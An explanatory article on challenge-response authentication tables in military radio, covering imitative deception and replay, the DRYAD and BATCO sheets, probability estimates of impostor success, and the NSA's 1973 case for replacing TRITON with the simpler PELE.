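# Challenge-response authentication tables in military radio communications

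## Why a voice on the radio needs proof of who is speaking

A challenge-response authentication table is a printed sheet that soldiers use to check whether a voice on the radio belongs to their own side. One operator reads out a short test item, typically a pair of letters, and the other finds it in his own copy and reads back the matching answer. Someone without the sheet has to guess. Armed forces have used such tables for decades, mostly on radios that cannot encrypt speech, and they replace each table after a few hours or days so that a lost or partly deduced table soon becomes useless. People who build AI systems now have a related problem, since a language model may receive text from its owner and from strangers through the same channel.

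### Nets, call signs and listeners

A radio net is a group of stations that share a frequency and can all hear one another. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Communication Equipment Practical Application*, a handout for new officers, lists the stations on an infantry company's net: the company command post, an observation post, the rifle platoons, the weapons platoon, and any attached or supporting units. The company commander runs the company over this net, and platoon commanders use it to call for mortar fire and direct where it falls. One false message could therefore move a platoon or put mortar rounds in the wrong place.

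Each station uses a call sign, a combination of letters and figures, in place of its unit's name. Stations receive their frequencies and call signs in a set of orders that the Department of the Army's *Glossary* lists as signal operation instructions. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board's *Communications Instructions* (2016), the voice radio manual for the forces of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, uses an imaginary net for its examples. Z34D is the net control station, which directs the traffic, and A192 and H795 are two of its subordinates. Operators give full call signs when they open the net. Later they may shorten them to the last two characters, so that Z34D becomes "4D", and two stations already talking to each other can often omit them.

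Call signs are meant to hide which unit is talking. They don't prove who is speaking, because a station with the call sign H795 has to say "H795" on the air, and anyone who hears it can say it too.

The Department of the Army's *Preventive Electronic Counter-Countermeasures Techniques* explains that any compatible receiver, friendly or enemy, will pick up a transmission if it is tuned to the right frequency and the signal is strong enough. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board considers interception impossible to detect or prevent, and tells operators to assume that a hostile listener records everything they send, even during exercises. It also points out that intercept receivers can pick up weaker signals, at greater distances, than ordinary sets can.

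Changing frequencies and call signs sets an eavesdropper back, though perhaps not far. The Department of the Army's *Techniques for Tactical Radio Operations* (2020) warns that many operators have recognizable voices or pet phrases, which can identify a unit even after its call signs have changed. A patient eavesdropper can learn the frequency, the call signs, the order in which stations answer and how people on the net tend to talk, and can then join in if he has a transmitter.

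### Imitative deception and replay

Imitative deception means entering an opponent's communications while posing as one of its own stations. The impostor may want to pass a false order or report, obtain information, or cause confusion. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board also warns of fake calls meant only to make stations transmit, so that the enemy can take a bearing on them. The Board expects deception to be rare in peacetime because an enemy will save it for war, when it does the most damage and operators are busy with urgent matters. American forces encountered a good deal of it in Vietnam.

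David Boak, who lectured on communications security to new staff at the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), observed in *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1973) that a deception is only worth the trouble if it makes the victim do something that hurts him. This puts the impostor at a disadvantage. Boak reasoned that the false message will often call for something that looks illogical or dangerous, so the receiver will want to double-check it if he can. An authentication table lets the receiver do that quickly over the same radio.

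An impostor can also record a genuine transmission and replay it later, instead of imitating a speaker himself. The voice, phrasing and call sign are then all correct, and only the timing is wrong. The recording can even come from a different radio net.

Replay rules out the simplest kind of proof, a daily password, because any enemy listening when a station first speaks it can use it from then on. A usable proof has to contain something that changes from one occasion to the next, such as a question an impostor could not foresee, a value tied to the time of sending, or a code that nobody will accept twice.

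### Authentication is separate from secrecy

Authentication means checking that a transmission comes from a genuine station, while secrecy means keeping outsiders from learning its content. Either can exist without the other. If Z34D orders a platoon to move in plain English and attaches a valid proof, the enemy can understand the order but could not have issued it himself. If the order is instead sent in a simple code without proof, an enemy who has not yet broken the code can still record the message and send it again. Boak thought that, for the simplest codes, an analyst could work out the probable meaning of most code groups from a handful of messages. The enemy could then compose messages of his own.

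Boak explains how machine encryption also authenticates the sender. Sender and receiver hold the same key, a secret setting that fixes exactly how the machine scrambles a message. The receiving machine can undo only the scrambling that this key produced, so a transmission from an outsider without the key comes out as rubbish. A message that decrypts properly must therefore have come from someone who holds the key, and he "would not have the key unless he was one of ours". Operators on such a circuit don't need to challenge each other.

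This argument assumes that the receiver can tell a proper decryption from rubbish, which is easy when the output is a human voice, and that only friends have the key. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board accepts the second assumption for secure nets, which encrypt every transmission with approved equipment. Its only exception is a friendly station that the enemy has captured intact. The Board also describes how an enemy can get around the equipment by imitating a friendly station without encryption and hoping that someone will switch off their own encryption to answer.

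Printed tables therefore matter most on unencrypted voice radio. The Board limits authentication to non-secure nets, and the Department of the Army likewise requires it on radios that do not use secure devices. When Boak was lecturing, much military voice radio was unencrypted because the United States did not yet have voice encryption equipment in quantity. Boak also listed advantages of printed codes that apply equally to authentication tables. A sheet costs a few cents, fits in a pocket and needs no power, and a soldier can destroy it with a match.

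### Two ways to prove it

The tables are named for the challenge-and-reply method, in which one station sends a randomly chosen test item and the other must return the matching answer from the shared table. In an example from the Combined Communications-Electronics Board, Z34D orders H795 to move at once. H795 is unsure that the order is real and tells the caller to authenticate "Charlie Oscar". Z34D looks up the pair and answers "Whiskey". H795 finds the same letter in its own copy and accepts the order.

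H795, the station being asked to act, chose the question, so an impostor with a recording of an earlier reply could have used it only if the same question happened to come up again. So far, only Z34D has proved its identity. H795 might itself be an enemy trying to get information, so the Board's rules require the challenger to answer a challenge in return, unless the other station already knows who the challenger is.

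Challenge and reply works only when both stations are free to transmit. When the receivers cannot or must not answer, for instance under radio silence, the sender uses transmission authentication, which means he sends the proof along with the message. In the Board's version of the same order, Z34D says "Move now" and adds the letters "Lima Tango", which a separate table assigns to that time of day. H795 checks the letters without sending a challenge. Boak, who calls this message authentication, rated it the more difficult of the two methods. He wanted it as a defense against an enemy who fakes a message or changes the address on a genuine one so that the wrong people act on it. It is difficult partly because the receiver cannot ask a fresh question, so the proof has to change with the time or come from a list of codes that each work once.

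Under the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's rules, operators must authenticate when they suspect a fraud, when a station joins a working net, when someone reports enemy contact in plain language, or when someone orders a unit to move or the net to change frequency. Under the same rules, they should not challenge without need. Each challenge takes time and reveals some information.

### A very small table

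Suppose two stations share the following sheet, which is invented for illustration and much smaller than one an army would issue. The first letter of a challenge gives the row, and the second gives the column.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | M | T | E | Q |
| **B** | X | K | R | T |
| **C** | H | W | B | N |
| **D** | R | F | Y | J |

The correct reply to the challenge "Charlie Bravo" is W. Only the letters inside the grid are secret, so an enemy who knows how the procedure works still cannot answer if he has not seen this sheet.

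An impostor without the table can still guess the reply, and the chance that he guesses correctly is called the guess factor. Here the reply is one of 26 letters, so if the table was filled at random, the guess factor is one in 26, or just under 4 percent. A two-letter reply, with a single correct answer to each challenge, would lower it to one in 676, but operators would have more to look up and say.

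The Combined Communications-Electronics Board has operators give a new challenge to a station that answers wrongly, and ignore the station only after three failures. This is sensible because tired people misread tables and radios distort letters, but it also helps an impostor. With a one in 26 chance on each independent guess, he would succeed within three guesses about one time in nine, though to use all three he must give two wrong answers to an operator who is already suspicious. The Board also suggests allowing about 30 seconds for a reply before issuing a new challenge, which limits the time he has to work out an answer.

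The cryptoperiod is the time for which one table is valid. When it ends, both stations discard the table and start on the next, and any reply the enemy has recorded is no more likely to be correct than a guess. Boak reports that American codes and keys in general typically lasted 24 hours, though a few lasted only six hours and a few others three days or more. A system that carried heavy traffic needed replacing sooner than one used for one message a day, because each transmission gives an analyst more material.

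### The listener hears the question and the answer

Interception is especially awkward for authentication because the stations read out both the plain text and its encipherment. A code or cipher is supposed to keep the plain text out of the enemy's hands, leaving an analyst with only the enciphered half. But Boak explains that asking for the authentication of "Alfa Bravo" is really asking how the system enciphers "Alfa Bravo", and the reply gives the answer. Every successful check therefore gives a listener a matched pair of plain text and cipher text that he knows to be correct.

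The small table above has only 16 possible challenges. After hearing five different ones answered, the enemy knows five of the 16 squares, so he has a 31 percent chance of knowing the answer to the next challenge if it is random. If he guesses when he doesn't know, his overall chance of answering correctly is about one in three. In a grid of 26 rows and 26 columns, five overheard pairs would cover less than 1 percent of the squares, so they would rarely give him the answer directly.

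A bigger grid does not help if the letters in it follow a pattern. If row C were filled with the consecutive letters V, W, X, Y, a listener who heard "Charlie Bravo" answered with W and suspected the pattern could write out the entire row, including three answers that nobody had ever transmitted. Patterns in a real table would be harder to spot, but finding them is an analyst's job, and matched pairs of challenges and replies are the best material for it. An enemy can also collect these pairs without waiting for friendly stations to transmit them, by posing as a friendly station, issuing challenges of his choosing and writing down the replies.

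By Boak's time, the better cipher machines could protect their keys even if an enemy had reams of plain text with the exactly matching cipher text. Older machines could not, and their users had gone to elaborate lengths to keep such pairs from the enemy. A paper table is at a disadvantage to any machine because an operator has to be able to work it by hand, in seconds, possibly under fire, and each use exposes a matched pair. Boak acknowledged that most of the authentication systems the Americans had produced over the years were slow, not very secure, or fit only for very small networks.

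## The DRYAD table and how operators use it

The U.S. military's DRYAD Numeral Cipher/Authentication System (KTC 1400 D) works much like the small table above but is large enough for real use. Every unit with a radio receives a set of matching sheets and uses each one for a short time, for example six hours, before moving on to the next. Operators use the same sheet to authenticate each other and to encipher short numbers, such as map coordinates, and neither task requires equipment or even a pencil.

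### The sheet

A DRYAD sheet has 25 rows, labelled A to Y down the left edge. Each row contains the letters A to Y in a random order. The digits 0 to 9 run across the top and divide every row into ten groups of letters. The digits 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 have two letters each. The other 13 letters are split among 0, 1, 2 and 5, which each have more than two, so one of them must have four and the others three each.

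Here are three neighboring rows, invented for illustration, with the group of four under 0.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | Q H T M | B X E | P D S | J W | F Y | A K R | O C | V I | L G | N U |
| **D** | R V G N | C I U | L Y A | T E | M P | H W O | S B | X J | F K | Q D |
| **E** | F O Y D | W A P | K G T | N I | X C | L U E | H R | M S | B V | J Q |

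Each row is a permutation of the letters A to Y, so every letter appears exactly once, as in rows C, D and E. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways to order 25 letters, so an enemy cannot realistically guess a whole row, but can learn parts of it by listening.

To find a reply, an operator goes to the row labeled with the challenge's first letter, finds the second letter in that row, and reads the letter directly below it. For "Charlie X-ray" he finds X in row C, in the middle of the group under 1, and reads the I below it. For "Delta Lima" he finds L in row D and reads the K below it in row E. These rows give the same two answers as the Army's *Authentication Table*, a page from a self-study course on radio jamming and deception.

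Every row of a DRYAD sheet has its own letter order, so the position of a challenge's second letter is secret. In the small table, that letter named a column anyone could locate. A listener who hears "Charlie X-ray" answered with "India" learns that I lies under X but not where in the row the two letters are, so he cannot use the exchange to work out what lies under X in any other row.

Units can agree beforehand on a different rule for finding the reply. For example, the reply could be the third letter to the right of the challenged letter in the same row, so "Charlie X-ray" would produce "Delta" here. The direction and number of places can vary. Stations also need a convention for row Y, which has no row below it. A private rule adds little protection if the enemy has the sheet, since he could usually deduce the rule from one or two overheard exchanges.

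### Enciphering a number

Suppose the operator at Z34D, the net control station from the earlier examples, wants to move the net to 32.25 MHz without revealing the new frequency to eavesdroppers. The operator needs to encipher the digits 3, 2, 2 and 5.

The operator picks two letters at random, say C and P. He goes to row C, finds P, and takes the letter immediately to its right, which is D. This is the "set letter", so he enciphers the number with row D. He sends C and P over the air so that the other station can find the same row, but he does not send D.

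In row D the digit 3 has the letters T and E, and Z34D picks E. For the first 2 he picks A from L, Y and A. He has to use a different letter when a digit repeats, so he picks L for the second 2. For the 5 he picks W. The message is "Echo Alpha Lima Whiskey". H795 finds row D in the same way, sees E under 3, A and L under 2, and W under 5, and reads off 3225. Z34D could have enciphered this number in 36 ways from the same row.

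Having several letters to choose from for each digit makes the code harder to break by counting how often each letter appears. If every digit had a single letter, a common digit would produce a common letter. The digits 0, 1, 2 and 5 probably have larger groups of letters because they appear more often in military messages, for example in clock times and round numbers, and spreading them over more letters evens out the counts.

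Army instructions for requesting casualty evacuation, published on GulfLINK (1996), the Pentagon's online archive of Gulf War records, require senders to use secure means in wartime and to encipher the request if they have only an ordinary radio. A sender with a DRYAD sheet uses one "set" line for both the map zone letters and the coordinates that follow. The sender also states that the letters are included, presumably because the receiver might otherwise decipher them as digits.

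Enciphering a number this way does not authenticate the sender. Boak's argument about encryption machines depended on an outsider's transmission deciphering to gibberish, but every letter in a DRYAD row stands for a digit. An impostor can announce two letters at random and add any four more, and those four will always decipher to a four-digit number. H795 might notice if the number were outside its radio's range, but would have no reason to suspect a plausible frequency or map reference. Z34D therefore has to authenticate its order as well as encipher the frequency.

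### Who challenges first

In U.S. Army training texts, the called station makes the first challenge. When Z34D calls H795 with an order to change frequency, H795 replies, "Authenticate Charlie X-ray". Z34D answers "India", then challenges H795 with "Delta Lima". H795 answers "Kilo", and each station has now shown that it holds the sheet.

A caller who wants to check the station he has reached must follow the same order. He says that he is prepared to authenticate, which invites the called station to challenge him, and he issues his own challenge only after answering.

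This makes it harder for an enemy to collect replies by calling genuine stations and challenging them, because he has to answer a challenge before he can issue one. But if he hears Z34D calling H795 and answers as H795, he becomes the called station and can challenge first. Z34D may then give him one correct reply before its own challenge exposes him, although the real H795 may well have answered too.

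The challenger waits no longer than 15 seconds for a reply, half the time the Combined Communications-Electronics Board suggests. If the reply is wrong or late, the challenger picks a new pair of letters at random. Changing the pair makes little difference to someone who is merely guessing. In three tries he would succeed 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent if the challenge stayed the same and he could rule out his earlier answers. The new pair matters much more against someone who uses the delay to search notes of earlier exchanges or get the answer from somewhere else, because it makes his work on the old challenge useless.

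A genuine operator may also need the second chance, for example if he is still using the previous sheet just after a changeover. However, a second attempt exposes another pair to anyone listening.

### When operators must authenticate

The Department of the Army requires authentication on radios without secure devices in a fairly long list of situations. An operator must authenticate when he:

- suspects that an enemy is on the net;
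- receives a challenge, unless answering would break radio silence;
- gives an order that affects the tactical situation, such as to change location, frequency or the target of artillery fire;
- reports enemy contact or gives an early warning, including in follow-up reports;
- makes his first transmission, or returns to the air after a long gap;
- cancels a message and the other station cannot recognize him.

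The Department of the Army prescribes transmission authentication, in which the proof accompanies the message, for four more situations: when an operator orders a station to begin or end radio silence, sends to a station already under radio silence, sends "in the blind" because the station he called has not answered, or sends a classified message in plain language with authorization.

Reports of enemy contact need authentication even if the operator uses a brevity list or an operations code. Brevity codes are standard words that shorten messages without hiding their meaning, so an enemy can learn them and use them correctly. Operations codes hide the meaning, but an enemy can still record a coded message and retransmit it.

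In 1987 the Army already gave its operators almost the same list. It also told radio and radar operators to require authentication on all transmissions. Authenticating every transmission would leave fewer openings for an impostor, but on a busy net it would also let an eavesdropper collect many pairs of challenges and replies.

### What a listener learns

The calculation below uses simple probability to estimate how quickly this happens. It does not come from a military source, and it assumes that the sheet is random, that operators choose their challenges at random, and that the enemy hears every exchange correctly.

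Start with one row. Suppose the enemy has heard replies to *m* of its 25 possible challenges. He now transmits as a friendly station and receives a random challenge from that row. With probability *m*/25 it is one he has heard, and he knows the answer. Otherwise he has to guess. Each letter appears only once in the row below, so he can rule out the *m* replies he has already heard and guess among the remaining 25 − *m*. His overall chance is

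$$\frac{m}{25} + \frac{25-m}{25} \times \frac{1}{25-m} = \frac{m+1}{25}.$$

His chance is 1 in 25, or 4 percent, before he has heard anything, 8 percent after one known pair, and 20 percent after four. Once he knows 24 pairs, he can deduce the last by elimination and will always be right, so the formula applies up to *m* = 24.

For the whole sheet, there are 625 possible challenges. If the enemy knows *N* different pairs and no row is complete, his chance of answering a random challenge is the average over the 25 rows, which comes to (*N* + 25)/625. Operators will sometimes repeat a challenge by accident, so *N* grows a little more slowly than the number of exchanges. After *n* random exchanges his expected chance is about

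$$1.04 - \left(\frac{624}{625}\right)^n.$$

An impostor's chance of answering a challenge correctly is about 8 percent after 25 exchanges and 19 percent after 100. If the challenger follows the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's rule and ignores a station only after three failures, an impostor with a 19 percent chance on each attempt would get through almost half the time.

These figures help explain why a sheet should last for hours rather than weeks. If stations on a net answered ten challenges an hour, the listener would hear 60 exchanges over a six-hour cryptoperiod, and his chance would rise to about 13 percent. It would reach about 36 percent if the sheet stayed in use for 24 hours, but a new sheet returns it to 4 percent.

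The number of stations sharing a sheet matters as much as the hours it is in use. An enemy with several receivers can pool what he hears, because a reply heard on one net is valid on every other net using the same sheet. If five nets each produced ten exchanges an hour from one sheet, he would have about a 42 percent chance of answering a challenge correctly after six hours. If he captures a sheet, he has every answer immediately.

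Static, distance and hills will lower the enemy's chance below this estimate, because he will miss some exchanges. Enciphered numbers could raise it, because they come from the same rows as the replies. For example, if the enemy later found Z34D's net on 32.25 MHz, he could infer that E belongs under 3 in whichever row the operator used.

The assumption that people choose challenges at random is the most likely to fail. Tired operators may keep returning to a few familiar letters. If they used only five letters for the row and five for the second letter, there would be 25 possible challenges instead of 625. After 25 exchanges, the listener would have about a two in three chance of answering the next challenge correctly, compared with 8 percent if the operators had chosen from the whole sheet. Picking letters by pointing at the page without looking would help operators more than having a bigger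 page.

### Asking twice

An operator who wants more assurance can issue two challenges and accept the caller only if both replies are correct. Someone guessing at random then has a 1 in 625 chance instead of 1 in 25. But each check exposes two challenge-reply pairs instead of one, so an eavesdropper learns the sheet about twice as fast.

The table shows an impostor's chance of passing a check under the same assumptions as before. In each check, one station proves its identity once.

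| Checks already made with the sheet | One challenge per check | Two challenges per check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 8% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 12% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 19% | 10% |
| 200 | 31% | 26% |

Two challenges are much better than one on a fresh sheet, but the advantage shrinks with use. It disappears at around 280 checks, when an impostor has about a 40 percent chance of passing either way. A net that replaced its sheet every six hours would have to make more than 45 checks an hour to reach that point, so faster exposure of the sheet is rarely a good reason to avoid a second challenge.

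The extra time is probably a more important drawback. Two challenges take about twice as long on the air, and the enemy can locate a longer transmission more easily. Genuine stations will also fail more often. If an operator makes a mistake on one reply in 20, he will fail nearly one double check in ten, and each failure leads to another challenge. It seems sensible to save the second challenge for orders that would do serious harm if false, such as an order to fire on a new target.

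### Britain's BATCO

The British Army introduced a comparable paper system, BATCO (short for Battle Code), in the early 1980s. BATCO is mainly used to encode messages. Operators turn words into numbers with a vocabulary card, then encipher the numbers with a printed sheet. They change the key for every message and encipher no more than 22 symbols with each key. Each side of a sheet usually lasts 24 hours.

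The BATCO sheet also has a separate authentication table, with 10 columns and 5 rows. Each cell contains a different two-digit number. The challenge is a pair of digits that identifies a cell, and the reply is the number inside it. Unlike with DRYAD, an enemy who works out the meaning of an enciphered message learns nothing about the replies, because the authentication table is separate from the cipher.

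BATCO's replies are also harder to guess at first. There are 100 possible two-digit numbers, so an impostor who has heard nothing has a 1 percent chance, compared with 4 percent for DRYAD. But BATCO has only 50 possible challenges, and the enemy soon hears a large share of them. On the same assumptions as above, he has a slightly better chance against BATCO than against DRYAD after two overheard exchanges. After 25, he has about a 40 percent chance against BATCO and 8 percent against DRYAD. The longer the enemy listens, the more the number of possible challenges matters compared with the length of the reply. The BATCO table would suit a small net that authenticates only a few times between changes.

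BATCO was largely obsolete by 2010, after the British Army had widely deployed its encrypted Bowman radios. Signals soldiers still learned it in case the secure equipment failed or was unavailable.

### Paper tables beside encrypted radios

American forces have also moved most of this work into the radio. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Communication Equipment*, another handout for new officers, cites a doctrine of protecting all circuits with cryptographic systems as far as possible. The Marines' main short-range radio, SINCGARS, can encrypt speech and change frequency about 100 times a second. To join a net in this mode, a radio needs the right set of frequencies, a key for the order in which it uses them, a voice encryption key, a net number, and a clock within about four seconds of the other radios' clocks. A stranger without these settings can't simply tune in and start talking.

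A genuine radio with an error in these settings, such as an old key or a clock that has drifted, cannot reach the net through the encrypted channel. Switching to unencrypted speech might restore contact, but would remove the protection that made challenges unnecessary.

The Department of the Army prefers to keep encryption on even when something else has gone wrong. For instance, if jamming disrupts a frequency-hopping net, radios without the newest hopping mode move to a single-frequency backup channel that is still encrypted. However, the Department warns that certain satellite links may have an unencrypted service channel, where operators' technical discussions can be useful to an enemy. It also still accepts manual encipherment with an approved operations code instead of an encryption device.

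ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), a list of standard radio words for all the American services, still includes "authenticate" as the word for requesting or answering a coded challenge. The entry is evidence that operators still need the procedure, but it is little indication of how many carry paper tables, because the definition fits a code from an electronic device equally well.

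The name DRYAD also survives in a casualty evacuation form in JSOM's *2023 SMOG Digital* (2023), a medical handbook. The form includes instructions for enciphering grid coordinates with DRYAD, including the rule about using the same "set" line for the zone letters. The wording is nearly identical to the Army instructions from the Gulf War archive, and a form can keep an old instruction long after most units have stopped using it. A medic with a working encrypted radio would not need the sheet, but it would help one whose encryption had failed and who had to send the position of a landing site over an open channel.

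## Why the NSA replaced a stronger table with a weaker one

In 1973 TRITON was the main authentication table for American ships, aircraft and field forces around the world. The NSA planned to replace it the next year with PELE (pronounced "paylay"), even though an impostor could guess PELE's replies about twice as often. Boak defended the plan in his lectures, saying that the people who had TRITON weren't using it much because it was so intricate. He expected them to use PELE far more.

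### Two letters against one

A TRITON reply has two letters, so there are 676 possible replies. The table allows as many as twelve correct replies to a single challenge, and Boak therefore gave the guess factor as 12 in 676, or 1 in 56. This is the worst case. A challenge with six correct replies would have a guess factor of 1 in 113.

A PELE reply has only one letter, which makes the guess factor 1 in 26. An impostor answering one challenge would have about a 1.8 percent chance of guessing correctly against TRITON and a 3.8 percent chance against PELE. With three attempts, which the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's rule allows, the chances rise to about 5 percent and 11 percent.

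Boak accepted that ordinary authentication would be far from perfectly secure so that a great many people could share one table and use it fairly quickly. Designers of paper systems could sometimes gain speed without giving up security. For example, he described two one-time pads, which are books of random key that people use once and throw away. The newer pad, ORION, was three times as fast as the older one, DIANA, but a page could encipher only about 10 words instead of 100, so users had to store and account for much more paper. The NSA made PELE faster by shortening the reply, which made it less secure.

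### Boak's case for the weaker table

Boak called it a communications security (COMSEC) "fact of life" that a perfect system gives no protection if its holders find it too complicated to use. He had learned this from his own mistakes. After the Second World War he looked for flaws in manual systems and designed new ones, and he thought a weak system should simply be fixed or thrown out. He devised "many a gloriously impractical system" and was dismayed when his superiors sometimes chose a less secure design because it was simpler, faster or cheaper, or just because it would work.

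By the time of the lectures, he held that the NSA had a duty both to provide sound systems and to make sure that people could and would use them. He warned that if security features were too elaborate, users would give up and keep talking in the clear. But he also warned that nothing would please the Soviet Union more than American systems much weaker than their makers believed. So the case for PELE depends on how much security it gave up and how much extra use it gained.

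### How much extra use PELE needed

A simple formula can compare the two. Let *u* be the share of occasions on which operators authenticate when they should, and *g* the guess factor. An impostor gets through if nobody challenges him, which has probability 1 − *u*, or if someone challenges him and he guesses correctly, which has probability *ug*. His total chance is

$$P = (1-u) + ug = 1 - u(1-g).$$

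In a hypothetical example, operators authenticate 20 percent of the time with TRITON and 80 percent with PELE. An impostor then gets through about 80 percent of the time against TRITON and 23 percent against PELE, even though PELE's replies are easier to guess.

The table below shows his chance at other rates of use, with an imaginary table that nobody could ever guess for comparison.

| Share of occasions on which operators authenticate | Unguessable table | TRITON | PELE |
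|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.0% | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 80.4% | 80.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 51.9% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 23.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The differences between columns are tiny compared with the differences between rows. If operators authenticate only one time in five, even a perfect table would barely improve on TRITON, because nearly all successful impostors are never challenged.

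PELE breaks even when

$$\frac{u_{\text{PELE}}}{u_{\text{TRITON}}} = \frac{1-g_{\text{TRITON}}}{1-g_{\text{PELE}}} \approx 1.02.$$

Operators would have to authenticate only about 2 percent more often with PELE than with TRITON. If they authenticated 50 percent of the time with TRITON, they would need to do so just over 51 percent of the time with PELE. If an impostor gets three guesses, the required increase is still only about 7 percent.

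Operators who already authenticated more than about 98 percent of the time with TRITON would have been less secure with PELE, even if they used it every time. The NSA planned to replace TRITON everywhere, so these operators would have lost a little security for the sake of everyone else. They might still have benefited indirectly if they relied on a less careful station that an impostor could otherwise have deceived.

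### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that an impostor cannot predict when he will be challenged. If four of five operators authenticate every time and the fifth never does, the average is 80 percent, and an impostor who calls one at random on a net using PELE gets through 23 percent of the time. But if he has listened to the net for a few days, he may know which operator never authenticates, and he can call that one and succeed every time, whichever table the net uses. A commander should therefore worry more about the least careful operator than about the average.

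False orders may look odd enough to check, which would reduce PELE's advantage. Operators who authenticate only 20 percent of ordinary traffic might challenge most of the orders that look wrong. If they challenged 90 percent of false orders with TRITON and 95 percent with PELE, an impostor would get through 12 percent of the time with TRITON and 9 percent with PELE, a difference of 3 percentage points instead of 57.

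More use also gives a listener more challenges and replies to record. Suppose there are 100 occasions to authenticate while one sheet is valid, so that at the invented rates he hears 20 exchanges with TRITON or 80 with PELE. If PELE has 676 possible challenges with random replies, hearing 80 exchanges raises his chance of answering the next one correctly from 4 percent to about 15 percent. He would then get past the net about 32 percent of the time, counting the times when nobody challenges him. This is worse than the 23 percent without any recorded exchanges, but much better than the 80 percent for TRITON, which he would reach even if he learned nothing from listening.

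The more serious uncertainty is how well each table resisted analysis. The guess factor applies to an impostor who knows nothing about the table, and Boak does not compare how quickly an enemy could reconstruct the two tables from overheard replies. If an enemy worked out all of PELE while it was still valid, *g* would become 1 and he would pass every challenge. Operators might also trust him more after a correct reply than if they had never challenged him. The specimen TRITON sheet in the lectures covers only six hours, 1800 to 2359, which would leave little time to reconstruct it, and the same would be true of PELE if its sheets lasted as long.

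### Two challenges with PELE

As with DRYAD, an operator using PELE could make up for the short reply by challenging twice. The chance of guessing two independent letters is 1 in 676, compared with 1 in 56 for a single TRITON challenge. The operator could save the second challenge for dangerous orders, whereas TRITON required its intricate procedure every time.

Requiring a second challenge could defeat the purpose, because operators may authenticate less often if it takes longer. Suppose they authenticate 80 percent of the time when only one PELE challenge is required. By the same formula, requiring two would do more harm than good if the rate fell below 77 percent as a result.

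A delay may also seem longer to operators than it is. With NESTOR, an American speech encryption device, a speaker had to wait up to 0.6 seconds after pressing the button before he could talk. Boak reported in his second volume of lectures, from 1981, that most pilots put the wait at about three seconds. A second challenge would take considerably longer than that, and a pilot under fire might skip it.

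### Was intricacy really the reason?

The weakest part of the argument is the evidence about use, because Boak gives no figures for how often people used TRITON. He may have had some, since he says that the NSA kept fairly careful records for most of its systems and that users sent in monthly reports of their encrypted traffic. He does not say whether those reports covered authentication, which produces no encrypted message to count. Some of the lecture is also still secret. *NSA re-releases Boak's Lectures*, a Cryptosmith blog post, describes how a censored version came out in 2008 and a government appeals panel later released a fuller one, but the fuller version still has a gap shortly before the description of TRITON.

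Evidence from the Vietnam War suggests that complexity drove people away from approved systems in general. Operators often skipped authentication, and NSA's *Remembering the Lessons* reports that communicators invented their own codes because they found the official ones too cumbersome and slow. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that someone who gives up on a difficult table will use a bad substitute and believe he is protected.

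However, the history of NESTOR shows that an agency can easily misjudge why people avoid its equipment. The stock eventually exceeded 30,000 devices, but the best estimates in 1970 suggested that only about one in ten was in use. Users complained that NESTOR reduced the range of their radios, but the NSA repeatedly tested it in the United States and found that it did not. Boak recounts that the agency's engineers then went to Vietnam and found that it typically reduced range by 10 percent or more. The earlier tests had used perfectly tuned radios, and maintenance crews in the field had neither the training nor the instruments to tune theirs as well.

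A study published in 1971 surveyed about 800 people who had some experience with NESTOR. About three quarters of those who answered said that worry about loss or compromise did not restrict their use of it. This is evidence against another popular explanation, that soldiers left NESTOR behind because it was classified and they feared punishment if they lost it. When asked about operational disadvantages, respondents most often said that NESTOR could not reach all the stations they needed to talk to. This answer accounted for 223 of 540 responses, while the delay before speaking accounted for only 46.

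NESTOR was a machine with batteries and cables, so these answers provide little direct evidence about TRITON, but they suggest that Boak's one-sentence explanation needed testing. For instance, a simpler sheet would not have helped if people avoided TRITON because some stations they called lacked the current sheet, and a faster one might have helped only a little if they saw no danger.

The Navy also increased use of NESTOR without changing the equipment. The admiral commanding American naval forces in Vietnam told his pilots he would ground them if they didn't use it, and he grounded some who disobeyed. Strict orders might also have increased use of TRITON within a single command, but they would have been harder to enforce among users spread across the world. They also would not have helped an operator who wanted to comply but could not find the reply in time.

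Boak concluded from NESTOR and more successful devices that people accept equipment when they see a need for it and it works reasonably well without getting in their way. On this view, PELE could remove one obstacle, but someone still had to convince operators that impostors were a real threat.

### Second thoughts about weak systems

The NSA later made a similar trade-off with PARKHILL, a voice scrambler that divided speech into fragments and rearranged them, giving an eavesdropper a new puzzle every tenth of a second. The agency knew that an enemy could solve it, but calculated that a good analyst might recover only a few seconds of speech per day. Boak thought the risk worth taking because the alternative was unencrypted speech. The agency's security analysts doubted that users would limit PARKHILL to short-lived tactical messages, and users did increasingly put it on telephone lines,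 although it was designed for long-range radios.

A weak system helps people who would otherwise have no protection, but it does harm if it replaces something better or encourages them to say more over the radio. PELE was less likely to encourage operators to say more, because authentication does not hide the content of a message. But an operator who trusted a single correct letter too much could still obey a dangerous order that he would otherwise have questioned.

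By 1981 Boak was less comfortable with manual systems in general. He wrote that the NSA had perhaps been too uncritical in accepting a large number of them, many fairly easy to break, on the theory that people would use them only for messages of limited value. He encouraged new staff to re-examine old premises, including some from his first volume. He didn't single out authentication tables or withdraw his argument about PELE.

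### Whether PELE entered service

It is unclear whether PELE replaced TRITON in 1974 as planned. The first volume of lectures describes the replacement as still to come, and the declassified text of the second, written seven years after the planned date, mentions neither table. *Operating Through Radio Jamming and Deception*, the Army course with the "Charlie X-ray" example, shows that the Army taught soldiers to use one-letter replies at some point. But it does not name PELE, and the example fits a DRYAD sheet just as well.

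## Proving an order genuine when nobody may answer

TRITON, PELE and DRYAD don't work when a control station orders its net to stop transmitting, because any station that challenged the order would break the silence. The control station instead uses transmission authentication, sending proof that the order is genuine with the order itself.

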